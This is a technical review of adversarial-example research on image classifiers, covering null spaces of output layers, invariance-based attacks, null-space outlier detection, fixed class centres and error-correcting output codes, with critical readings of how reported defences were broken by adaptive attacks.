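In a typical image network, many feature changes leave every logit unchanged because they lie in the null space of W. Some researchers see this as a source of adversarial examples, and others see it as a form of robustness. This depends on which of these feature changes can be produced by changing the input, and on whether they should affect the classification.

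### The universality conjecture

In *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Zou, Su and colleagues call a feature direction v "adversarial" if moving the features any distance along it leaves the softmax output unchanged. The name is confusing because an ordinary adversarial perturbation changes the prediction.

Their first theorem is that these directions span at least d − K dimensions, which follows from the dimension of the null space of W. The number can be one higher because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

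The second theorem follows from the first. If there are more features than classes, the region of feature space that belongs to a class extends to infinity in at least one direction, along which the class probabilities stay constant. With fewer features, the region can be bounded. For example, with two features and four classes, one class's region can be a closed triangle.

Both theorems assume that every list of d numbers is a possible feature vector, which is false for many networks. ResNet-50's features are averages of ReLU outputs (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero), so none of them can be negative. Suppose a classifier has two such features and its logits depend only on their sum. The null direction is then (1, −1), but features that start at (2, 1) can move along it only as far as (3, 0) or (0, 3).

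Zou and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples are universal. They suggest that, for most feature maps and any two images x and x′ from different classes, there is an image imperceptibly close to x whose features equal those of x′ plus some change in the null space of the last-layer weights. That image would have exactly the same logits as x′. They exclude output layers in which two decision boundaries are parallel, and they give no proof.

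The size of the null space is weak support for this conjecture. To first order, the attacker needs an input change δ with WJδ = z′ − z, where z and z′ are the logits of the two images. On ImageNet that is 1,000 equations in 150,528 unknowns, so a solution usually exists. Whether it is imperceptible depends on how far apart the logits are and how strongly they respond to the pixels, and the null space of W affects neither. In the three-class example, adding a thousand features with zero weight would add a thousand dimensions to the null space but leave the distance to the nearest boundary at 0.447.

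Robust networks are also evidence against a broad reading of the conjecture. The model that leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10 has far more features than its ten classes, so its last layer has a large null space, yet the known attacks fail on most test images. This doesn't disprove the conjecture, since a better attack may exist and the conjecture covers only "most" feature maps. But it does show that a network with a large null space can be much more robust than ordinary training makes it.

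### Harmless perturbations

*Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) studies the same kind of direction in every layer of a network, using the term "harmless perturbations". If a linear layer multiplies its n inputs by a matrix A, the input changes it ignores form a subspace of dimension n − rank(A).

A convolutional layer slides small filters, called kernels, over an image. This is also a matrix multiplication, so the formula applies to it. If the kernels are independent, the dimension of the space of input changes that the layer ignores is the number of inputs minus the number of outputs, or zero if there are more outputs than inputs.

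As with W, only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the null space has an effect, and that part is the shortest perturbation with the same effect. Chen and colleagues infer that the size of a perturbation is not decisive for an attack. Adding a null-space component does enlarge an adversarial perturbation without weakening it, but the attacker needs a small one. The gradients of an l2 version of PGD already lie in the row space of the first layer, so apart from the random starting point, there is almost no null-space component to remove.

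The main experiment added several kinds of perturbation to CIFAR-10 images and measured how much a ResNet-50's outputs changed. The entries below are root mean squared errors for perturbations whose sizes are multiples of a base size ε.

| Perturbation | ε | 4ε | 16ε | 32ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 6.20 | 5.54 | 6.66 | 11.27 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 0.81 | 3.39 | 5.00 |
| Least harmful direction | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0053 | 0.0105 |
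| Harmless | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The errors in the last row are about the size of double-precision rounding errors. For layers with no null space, the "least harmful direction" is the input direction with the smallest singular value, and the error grows in proportion to the size of the change along it.

These results confirm the algebra, but the null space in question belongs to the first layer, and the researchers had to create it. The usual first layer of a ResNet has 64 kernels, which turn the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 16,384, so it normally ignores nothing. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a layer of ten kernels, followed by one of 64. Their other tests used other layers:

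| Layer | Network | Inputs − outputs | Where the change enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution, reduced to 10 kernels | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 3,072 − 2,560 = 512 | Pixels |
| A convolution inside the network | ResNet-18 | 4,096 − 2,048 = 2,048 | Inputs of that layer |
| A convolution inside the network | ResNet-50 | 16,384 − 4,096 = 12,288 | Inputs of that layer |
| Last linear layer | Small fully connected network | 32 − 10 = 22 | Last-layer features |

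When testing the inner convolutions, they also removed the skip connections, which would have carried the change around the layer. Only the first row of the table is about changes to pixels. The test on the last layer changed the features directly, so it doesn't show that any image could produce those changes.

Chen and colleagues obtained a harmless direction by taking a PGD perturbation, keeping only its null-space part and rescaling that part to 8/255. They then multiplied it by up to 256 and saw no effect on accuracy. At a factor of 256, the pixel changes are about eight times the full range of valid pixel values, so no real image file could store them.

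They also propose using harmless perturbations to hide private images from people while still letting a model on someone else's server classify the images. Their altered images differed more from the originals than images with Gaussian noise did on one similarity measure, but less on another. The harmless perturbations did not reduce accuracy, while the noise reduced it by 32.46 points.

An attacker who has the weights can't recover the original image exactly, because infinitely many originals fit the altered one, but the alteration still gives little privacy. The attacker can project the altered image onto the row space of the first layer, which removes all the added noise and leaves the original's components in 2,560 of 3,072 dimensions. The attacker could probably fill in much of the rest with a model of natural images.

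### What nonlinear layers add, and which changes an input can reach

Nonlinear layers can also ignore some changes. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces all others with zero, so its output stays the same if the positive numbers stay fixed and the others remain at or below zero. An entry of −3, for example, can fall by any amount but rise by at most 3. These changes therefore don't form a subspace, and they differ from image to image.

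Pooling layers summarise each small block of a feature array as a single number. Average pooling ignores changes that sum to zero within a block. Max pooling keeps only the largest number, so the smaller ones can change freely as long as none exceeds it. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU activations don't ignore any changes, because they turn different inputs into different outputs.

A change deep inside the network matters only if some input change produces it. Chen and colleagues state this condition for a linear layer followed by a nonlinear one. The ignored change must lie in the column space of the first layer's matrix, which is the set of all outputs the matrix can produce. To first order, the same condition applies to the last layer, so a null direction v of W is reachable from an image only if some input change δ satisfies Jδ = v. In the three-class example, the third pixel moves the third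 feature, so the null direction is reachable. If the third row of J were all zeros, W would have the same null space, but no small change to the pixels would move the features along it.

### Logit metamers

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoided the reachability problem by building a classifier in which every step has an exact inverse. The network therefore has as many outputs as inputs. The first K outputs are the logits, and the others, which they call nuisance variables, do not affect the decision. This is equivalent to a W that copies K of the features and gives the rest zero weight, so the nuisance variables span its null space. The inverse gives an input that produces any chosen change in these variables.

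The loss in accuracy was modest. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.50%, compared with 30.43% for a ResNet-18 and 24.70% for a ResNet-50.

Running the network backwards on the logits of one image and the nuisance variables of another produces a logit metamer. (In colour science, metamers are different mixtures of light that look the same.) The resulting image looks like the one that supplied the nuisance variables, but it has exactly the other image's logits, and so the same probabilities as that image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Almost any picture could be given almost any set of logits in this way.

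Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, which is not invertible. They used gradient descent on one image's pixels to match its logits to another's, although the match was only approximate.

These images nearly fit Zou and colleagues' conjecture, since each one looks like x and has the logits of x′. But the method doesn't limit their pixel distance from x, so although it supports the claim that such images exist, it doesn't show that they are imperceptibly close to x.

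### Why ignoring a direction can be a failure

Every classifier with fewer logits than pixels gives the same logits to many different images. This is usually what people want, since a dog should still be classified as a dog when the background changes. It becomes a problem when a change alters the true class of an image but not the classifier's output. Jacobsen and colleagues call the resulting image an invariance-based adversarial example.

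*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. Points lie on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. It still gets nearly 100% of test points right, because those ten coordinates usually account for only about 2% of the squared distance from the centre.

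An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the ten ignored coordinates until the point is on the outer sphere. For a typical point, this takes a change of length 0.7, and the classifier's output doesn't change. Ignoring these useful coordinates also permits an ordinary attack. The attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, increasing the ignored coordinates and shrinking the others, until the classifier places it on the inner sphere.

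Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) trace the problem partly to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards logits that predict the label but does not penalise the network for leaving other information about the class unused. In a normally trained network, a second classifier given only the nuisance variables was more accurate than the logits.

Their remedy is to train this second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables while training the network to make it fail. This removes information about the class from the ignored variables. They tested this on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut, which was either a single added pixel whose position indicated the class or a different background texture for each digit class. The shortcut was missing or scrambled at test time.

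| Network and training | Error without the pixel | Error with scrambled textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper's stated improvement of up to 38 points is relative to the ResNet. With the same architecture, the new loss lowers the error by 22 and 14 points. That is still a real gain, but the remaining errors are very high for handwritten digits.

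### Training for robustness can make the classifier ignore too much

Adversarial training pushes a classifier to give the same prediction at every point within a fixed distance of a training image. A useless classifier that gives the same answer to every input would fully meet this requirement. A less extreme problem occurs when the true class changes somewhere within that distance, because the classifier is then trained to give the wrong answer there.

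A linear classifier's sensitivity to perturbations depends on the largest singular value of its weight matrix, while its excessive invariance depends on the smallest singular values and the null space. Jacobsen and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that sensitivity and invariance can vary independently, so a measure that reduces one problem may not reduce the other.

A classifier that first rounds every pixel of a digit to black or white shows how ignoring small input changes can conflict with detecting meaningful ones. Most pixels in MNIST are already close to black or white, so small changes usually disappear in the rounding, and the classifier is hard to attack. But a stroke drawn in a grey just below the rounding threshold also disappears. When such a stroke turns a 1 into what a person sees as a 4, the classifier still receives the same black-and-white 1 as before.

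They also ran a test with people. For each MNIST test digit, the attack searches the training set for the most similar image with another label, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. It then alters the test digit to resemble that image. One version limits the number of changed pixels (the l0 norm). It changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The other version changes each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a common limit for robust MNIST models.

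The attack does not use the classifier at all. Forty people labelled the results, and their most common answer differed from the original label for 55 of 100 images in the l0 version and 21 of 100 in the l-infinity version. Jacobsen and colleagues then checked how often various classifiers agreed with people on these successful images:

| Classifier | 55 images, l0 | 21 images, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
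| No defence | 54% | 0% |
| PGD training, l-infinity | 56% | 0% |
| PGD training, l2 | 27% | 5% |
| Sparse Fourier defence against l0 attacks | 38% | 0% |
| Analysis by Synthesis (a learned model of each digit) | 58% | 0% |
| Analysis by Synthesis, black-and-white input | 47% | 0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that robust models are more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones. The table supports this only in part. The undefended classifier was also wrong on every l-infinity image, so robust training can't have increased the errors there. On the l0 images, the sparse Fourier defence supports the conclusion most clearly, since it agreed with people on about nine fewer images than the undefended classifier. Analysis by Synthesis did slightly better than no defence. PGD training with an l2 limit did much worse than no defence, but the changes were larger than those covered in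 that model's training.

The study better supports a narrower conclusion, that input changes within the limits researchers treated as standard can change a digit's correct label. When they do, a classifier that keeps its original prediction is wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defences against ordinary attacks reduce accuracy on invariance-based ones. They also defeated models with certified robustness, whose predictions are proven to stay the same within some distance of an input. The researchers found images within that distance that people put in a different class, so the guaranteed prediction was wrong for those images. They attribute the problem to "overly-robust" features in standard datasets, which predict the label well enough that a classifier can rely on them and ignore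 everything else.

### Detecting outliers from the null-space component

A defender can keep the classifier as it is and use the ignored part of the features to reject suspicious inputs. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, do this with a score for each fully connected layer:

s = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

The score is the length of Ph divided by the length of h, where h is the layer's input and P projects it onto the row space of the layer's weights. The score is 1 if the layer uses all of h and 0 if it uses none. In the two-feature example with the weight row (3, 4), the vector (5, 0) has length 5 and its projection has length 3, so its score is 0.6.

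During training, Cook and colleagues add 0.1 times the sum of these scores to the loss. This pushes the features into the null space, except for the part used to recognise the known classes. The features of an input from an unknown class should then have only a small row-space component, and the system flags any input whose score falls below a threshold. The method is also suited to detecting inputs with a lot of added null-space noise, which lowers the score without affecting the prediction.

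The method was tested on CIFAR-10, with some classes treated as known and the others as outliers. A WideResNet, a common convolutional network, supplied 64 features per image, and a small network with 32 hidden units classified them. The extra loss term had almost no effect on accuracy. Averaged over all 252 ways to choose five known classes, the score detected outliers better than several standard methods but worse than three others, including one that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours.

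Even this result may be too favourable, because the WideResNet had been trained on all ten classes. Its features already separated the classes that the test then treated as unknown.

The experiments did not include adversarial perturbations, and there is little reason to expect the score to detect them. An attack has to change the part of the features in the row space, and the score measures only how large that part is compared with the whole. In the three-class example, the original features (2, 1, 10) have a score of 0.218. The shortest perturbation that reaches a tie gives the features (1.8, 1.8, 10), with a score of 0.247. Because the score rises, a detector that flags low scores would accept the image.

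A stricter detector could also flag unusually high scores. The attacker could then raise the third pixel by 0.138, which changes no logit and brings the score back to 0.218. This increases the size of the whole perturbation from 0.447 to 0.468, about 5%. In a real network, the attacker would add a penalty to the attack's loss to keep the score normal. This adds one condition for each monitored layer, and the attacker can adjust thousands of pixels to satisfy it.

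Logit metamers would probably pass too. A metamer's logits come from one ordinary image and its nuisance variables from another, so both parts would usually have a normal length. A detector could catch the metamer only by checking whether the two parts belong together, which the score does not measure.

### Fine-tuning transformers on null-space noise

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, try to improve robustness by making the network ignore more input changes. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and multiplies each patch by a matrix to get a list of numbers, the patch embedding. When the embedding has fewer numbers than the patch, this first layer has an exact null space. This null space occurs in standard models, unlike the one in the modified ResNets.

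| Model and patch size | Numbers per patch | Embedding length | Null-space dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-small, 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base, 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large, 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

ViT-small ignores half of all input dimensions with the smaller patches and seven-eighths with the larger ones. Liu and colleagues used directions in this exact null space to stamp a conference logo visibly onto photographs without changing any of the model's predictions. But the null space gave ViT-small very little protection against the fast gradient sign method, which cut its accuracy from 74.19% to 13.79% while changing each pixel value by at most 1/255.

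The rest of a transformer is nonlinear, so Liu and colleagues search there for approximate null-space noise, a single vector that barely changes the output when added to the patch embeddings of every image. The search starts from large random noise and uses gradient descent to reduce the noise's effect, stopping once the average change in the class probabilities is below 0.03. The network then trains for 40 steps on both clean and noisy embeddings, and the search begins again. The 20 rounds of training use about a tenth of ImageNet, but the searches take as much time as eight full passes of ordinary training.

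The noise vectors became longer over the rounds, which suggests that the set of ignored changes did grow. Accuracy also improved:

| Test | ViT-small before | ViT-small after | ViT-base before | ViT-base after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.19% | 77.47% | 77.68% | 81.42% |
| Fast gradient sign, 1/255 | 13.79% | 25.95% | 25.65% | 36.50% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 4.63% | 9.37% | 12.54% | 14.23% |
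| Patch-Fool (attacks selected patches) | 0.68% | 19.10% | 15.92% | 23.52% |

The fast gradient sign test is weak because it takes a single step and limits the perturbation to a quarter of the size usually allowed on ImageNet. Both models had little accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises each perturbation over many steps. Liu and colleagues report no results under PGD or AutoAttack. When they applied the method to a ViT-base that already had a form of adversarial training, the model's accuracy under the fast gradient sign attack rose only from 48.80% to 48.98%.

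It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the null space. In a control experiment, fine-tuning ViT-small on random Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under the fast gradient sign attack to 23.18%, about three-quarters of the improvement from null-space noise. Random noise was slightly better on images with blur, fog and similar corruptions. Null-space noise did better on a newer set of ordinary ImageNet photographs, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 62.2%, so it seems to do less damage to normal performance.

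Enlarging the null space does not by itself remove the harmful directions. The logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s responded to only one direction in its 784-pixel input space, so it had the largest null space a useful linear classifier can have, yet it failed on nearly every perturbed digit. Fine-tuning on null-space noise starts from changes that already have little effect and trains the network to ignore larger versions of them. Attackers look for the changes with the greatest effect, and so does adversarial training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-small with two PGD-based methods, its accuracy under the fast gradient sign attack was about 39% with either, compared with 26% with their own null-space method.

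## Output vectors fixed in advance

Ordinary training adjusts W and the feature map together. Some defences choose the output vectors first, one per class and far apart, and then train only the feature map, so that each image's features end up near the vector of its class. An attacker should then have to move the features further to change the prediction. The size of the pixel change needed to do this also depends on the feature Jacobian J, which these methods don't control directly.

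### Max-Mahalanobis centres

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, began with an idealised problem. Suppose that the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud around a centre μ_k, that all clouds have the same spread, and that all classes are equally common. The best classifier then picks the nearest centre, and the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their centres. The average distance from a feature vector to that boundary grows with the distance between the centres, and is close to half of it once the clouds are well separated. The most robust arrangement in feature space is therefore the one in which the closest pair of centres is as far apart as possible. (The Mahalanobis distance measures length in units of the cloud's spread, which here is the same as ordinary distance.)

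For K centres that sum to zero and have length at most ρ, the best arrangement gives every centre length ρ and every pair the dot product −ρ²/(K − 1). This is the simplex equiangular tight frame, which ordinary training often approaches by itself. The centres form an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. The arrangement exists only if K is at most d + 1.

The algorithm builds the centres one at a time. The first lies along the first axis. For each later centre, the algorithm sets one coordinate after another so that the dot product with each earlier centre is −1/(K − 1), then sets the next coordinate to make the length 1. With three classes, this gives (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). Finally, the algorithm multiplies all centres by ρ. Cross-validation on CIFAR-10 gave ρ = 10.

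Ten such centres lie 14.9 apart. Ten perpendicular vectors of the same length would lie 14.1 apart, so the optimal arrangement increases the distance by about 5%. With 1,000 classes, the increase is 0.05%. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, so it is easy to place the centres far apart. Longer centres don't help by themselves. If ρ doubles, the feature map has to produce features twice as long, which doubles its Jacobian too, so the first-order distance to the boundary in pixels stays the same.

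A ResNet-32 with fixed centres reportedly kept 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an iterative attack (PGD without the random start) at an l-infinity limit of 0.04, or about 10/255. The same network with an ordinary output layer kept 5.5%. At a limit of 0.20, where the changes to the image are plainly visible, the defended network's reported accuracy was still 89.7%.

That should have been a warning, because a perturbation of 51/255 in every pixel ought to do far more damage than one of 10/255. The paper also contained evidence that the iterative attack was failing, since the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the same network on nearly every image with an average distortion of 2.80 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. That was about four times the distortion needed to fool the ordinary network, but still small.

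### The squared-distance loss

The 2018 method trained the feature map with cross-entropy. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the centres and replaced the loss with

L = ½‖h − μ_t‖²

where t is the true class. Their argument starts from the fact that cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. Training can keep lowering it by pushing features further out, and it gives no direct signal about where in the feature space they should settle. The squared distance fixes a target for all d coordinates, including the part of h in the null space of W, so the features of a class gather tightly around one point.

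Pang and colleagues describe this gathering as a rise in sample density, the number of training points per unit of feature-space volume. Near features with loss C, the density is proportional to C^(−(d − 1)/2) times the number of training images in the class with about that loss, so it grows very fast as C approaches zero. Earlier theoretical work had found that robust learning can need many more samples than ordinary learning. Pang and colleagues suggest that a dense region would supply enough samples locally.

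This last step is weak because the attacker perturbs pixels, and compressing the features leaves the training images as sparse in pixel space as before. A feature map could send every training image exactly to its centre, giving zero loss, and still send a slightly perturbed image to a different centre. The loss does not limit J between the training points.

The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were more modest than those of 2018, and the attacks were better:

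| Training | Clean | Targeted PGD-50 | Untargeted PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% |
| 2018 method | 92.4% | at most 1% | 9.7% |
| Squared distance, random centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| Squared distance, optimal centres | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |
| Cross-entropy, adversarial training | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% |
| Squared distance, adversarial training | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% |

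A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong class. In the second row, largely the same researchers retested the 2018 defence, and its 91% fell to almost zero. Random centres of equal length achieved about 70% of the untargeted gain over cross-entropy, so even on these figures the loss mattered more than the optimal angles. In the last two rows, which use untargeted attacks in training, the fixed centres add about one point.

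### Nearest-centre classification is a linear layer

A classifier that picks the nearest centre looks different from one that multiplies the features by a weight matrix. For centres of equal length they are the same. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μ_k·h + ‖μ_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last when all centres have length ρ. The nearest centre is then the one with the largest dot product μ_k·h. This dot product is the logit of a linear layer whose weight rows are the centres and whose constants b are zero. If the network applies softmax to −½‖h − μ_k‖², the shared terms cancel, and the probabilities are exactly those of the linear layer. Pang and colleagues write out this identity for the 2018 method. Centres of unequal length also give a linear layer, with b_k = −½‖μ_k‖².

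With the three centres above and features (0.8, 0.3), the squared distances are 0.13, 2.01 and 3.05, and the dot products are 0.80, −0.14 and −0.66. Both rules pick class 1. A third feature with the value 5, for which every centre has the value 0, would add 25 to every squared distance and leave the dot products unchanged.

The results for an ordinary W therefore still apply, including the limit of K − 1 feature directions. Because the centres sum to zero, W has rank K − 1 even before softmax, so only nine feature directions affect the logits on CIFAR-10. Fixing the centres can make the network more robust only if it causes training to produce a better feature map.

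### What the adaptive attack found

Tramèr and colleagues first looked at the logits of the squared-distance network. The largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200, as expected, since the squared distance between two centres of length 10 is 222. A gap this large saturates the softmax. The wrong classes get probabilities around 10⁻⁸⁷, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes in single precision. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered the accuracy from 24% to 18%.

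They then dropped cross-entropy and minimised ‖h − μ_k‖², once for each wrong class k. At a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy fell below 0.5%, no better than that of an undefended network.

Pang and colleagues had put their own loss into PGD, so Tramèr and colleagues were not quite right to write that the defence had come without an adaptive evaluation. The untargeted version of Pang and colleagues' attack maximised the distance from the true centre, μ_t. As the algebra above shows, this can fail because features can move away from μ_t through the null space of W, which raises the attack's loss indefinitely but never changes the predicted class. In the three-class example, the attack could use its whole budget on the third feature. The targeted version used essentially the same loss as the later successful attack, but apparently with one target per image instead of all nine.

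Results in the original paper also suggested that the robustness was weak. The untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average l2 perturbation of 0.17, which is more than the 0.07 it needed against the cross-entropy network but well below the usual test limit of 0.5. Accuracy under a gradient-free attack was 57% when the attack estimated each gradient from 128 samples, but fell to 37% when it used 8,192.

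Tramèr and colleagues attacked the network that had no adversarial training, as the starting figure of 24% shows. The adversarially trained version is a separate case, and it keeps much of the robustness it gained from that training. Its one-point advantage over cross-entropy is doubtful, though, because the two networks faced different attacks, and the attack on the network with fixed centres was inefficient.

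### Error-correcting output codes

A second family of defences takes its output vectors from coding theory, where a sender adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if noise corrupts a few bits. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, treat the class label as the message and the adversarial perturbation as the noise. They assign each class a codeword, a list of N entries that are each +1 or −1, and train the network to output the codeword of the correct class.

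The number of positions in which two codewords differ is their Hamming distance. If every pair differs in at least D positions, the nearest codeword is still the right one after up to (D − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. Here is a code with three classes and six bits:

| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | − | − | − | − |
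| 3 | − | − | + | + | − | − |

Every pair of rows differs in four positions, so the code corrects one error. If an image of class 1 produces the output + + + + + −, that output differs from the first codeword in one position and from each of the others in three, so the classifier still picks class 1. If bit 5 is wrong too, the output differs from each of the three codewords in two positions, so the classes tie.

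Bits 5 and 6 have identical columns. Both separate class 1 from the rest, so a perturbation that flips one will probably flip the other. Large distances between rows help little if the errors occur together, so a good code also needs columns that differ.

For CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami used ten perpendicular rows of a 16 by 16 Hadamard matrix as the class codewords. Any two codewords differ in eight positions, the most possible for ten codewords of this length, so the code corrects three errors. To make the errors less dependent on each other, they trained four separate networks with four output bits each. Tanh maps each output u_j to between −1 and 1, and the score of class k is the sum over j of A_kj · tanh(u_j), where A is the table of codewords. The classifier sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total to get probabilities.

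The argument for this design is that one-hot targets, which have a single 1 in the position of the class, are only a Hamming distance of 2 apart, so changing one output can be enough to cause an error. Verma and Swami observed Jacobians of similar size for one-hot outputs and for this design, and inferred that an attacker who must change the outputs more must also change the pixels more.

Hadamard codewords are perpendicular, as one-hot vectors are. Apart from their length, they are a rotated copy of the one-hot vectors, which a linear layer could produce. The code adds only the tanh, which stops an attacker from overriding several correct bits by pushing one output to an extreme value. The attacker can still change several outputs at once. The first-order bound of K − 1 input directions also holds here, whatever the number of bits.

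### Attacks on output codes

The reported accuracy was 57% at a limit of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. With pixels between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can get more than about 10% of identical images right when they come from ten equally common classes, so the attack must have been failing.

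They found that the code applied a squashing function, a logarithm and a softmax, and that the attack's loss then took another logarithm. Together, these steps made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the squashing function and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss on differences between scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, and stopped at the first success.

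Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, tried the harder task of forcing a wrong class chosen at random. Their attack works on the outputs before the tanh. At each step it finds the output that agrees least with the target codeword and pushes it towards agreement. It succeeded on 98.6% of 300 CIFAR-10 images, with a typical change of about 3 steps out of 255 per pixel value. An ordinary network needed about 2.6 steps for a success rate of 100%, so the code only slightly increased the distortion required.

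On traffic signs, with 32 classes and a 32-bit code, the new attack succeeded on 93.3% of images, while a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the code succeeded on 42.3%. A longer code can evidently make a general-purpose attack look much weaker than it should.

Verma and Swami had also reported that their networks gave most adversarial images low probabilities, which would make them easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack until every output agreed with the target codeword by a set margin. The average probability of the wrong class then rose to 0.993, above the 0.908 that clean images received for their true class, and the attack still succeeded on 82.7% of images.

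### Fully separate networks

The codes might still work if the bits really failed independently. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested this by varying how much the sub-networks share. They generated codewords at random, subject to minimum distances between both rows and columns, and ran 200-step attacks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 0.031. Several versions of the attack removed the tanh or used a loss on score differences. The lowest accuracies were:

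| Sub-networks | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of four share early layers | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Pairs share early layers | 7.1% | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| Fully separate | 26.4% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

An ordinary ensemble of 16 separate ten-class networks fell to 0.0%, so using separate networks doesn't by itself explain the result in the last row. Code length doesn't explain it either, since the 16-bit code did slightly better than the 64-bit code even though it corrects only three errors rather than 15. Philippon and Gagné attribute this to the shorter code's columns, which differ more from each other.

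The 26.4% accuracy is probably too high. Plain PGD left the same network with 41.1%, and keeping the last successful perturbation instead of the final one lowered this to 26.4%. The attack was therefore finding adversarial images and then moving away from them, which suggests that its steps, each a third of the perturbation limit, were too large. Smaller steps, several random starts and a separate run for each wrong class would likely have succeeded on more images. The result is supported by the fall in accuracy to about zero at a limit of 0.08, which means these networks don't show the obvious symptom that revealed the problem with the 2019 version.

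Philippon and Gagné also combined the code with adversarial training. The usual method attacks the whole ensemble, but fooling a 16-bit code takes only four wrong bits, so many of the sub-networks train on perturbations aimed at others. Attacking each sub-network separately worked better. With two attack steps in training, it gave 41.6% accuracy under attack and 80.7% clean accuracy, compared with 34.2% and 80.5% for the usual method. With five steps, accuracy under attack rose to 44.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 75.2%.

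Madry and colleagues' single adversarially trained network has 44.04% accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack. The comparison is rough because that network is larger than any of the 16 here, but Philippon and Gagné report no adversarially trained single network of their own design. Without one, readers can't separate the effect of the code from that of the adversarial training.

A similar doubt applies to *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), which reports scores up to 17.4 points higher than those of Verma and Swami's ensembles on CIFAR-10. This improvement is hard to interpret because the earlier ensembles' score came from faulty gradients. The paper also reports that combining its method with adversarial training scores about 18 points higher than adversarial training alone. However, the combined method attacks the whole ensemble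 during training, the approach that scored 34% to 36% in Philippon and Gagné's tests.

### Hypersphere embedding

Later work still studied how the output vectors are arranged but relied on adversarial training for most of the robustness. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lets the network learn its output weights again and fixes only their length. It scales each row of W and each feature vector to length 1, so that every logit is the cosine of the angle between the two. During training it subtracts a margin of 0.2 from the cosine of the true class and multiplies all cosines by 15 before softmax. The true class then has the largest logit only if its cosine exceeds every other by more than 0.2.

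Scaling the features doesn't change the predicted class, since it divides all logits by the same number. Pang and colleagues argue that it helps in training because, without it, part of each attack step goes into changing the length of the features, which doesn't affect the prediction when b is zero. On a normally trained network, a two-step attack reduced accuracy to 50.37% without the scaling and to 33.75% with it.

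On CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, the method seemed to add roughly six points to adversarial training. The attack's loss accounts for most of that:

| Attack | Adversarial training | With hypersphere embedding |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 53.97% | 59.36% |
| PGD-500 | 51.63% | 57.59% |
| PGD-20 with the training loss | – | 55.25% |
| PGD-500 with the training loss | – | 52.54% |

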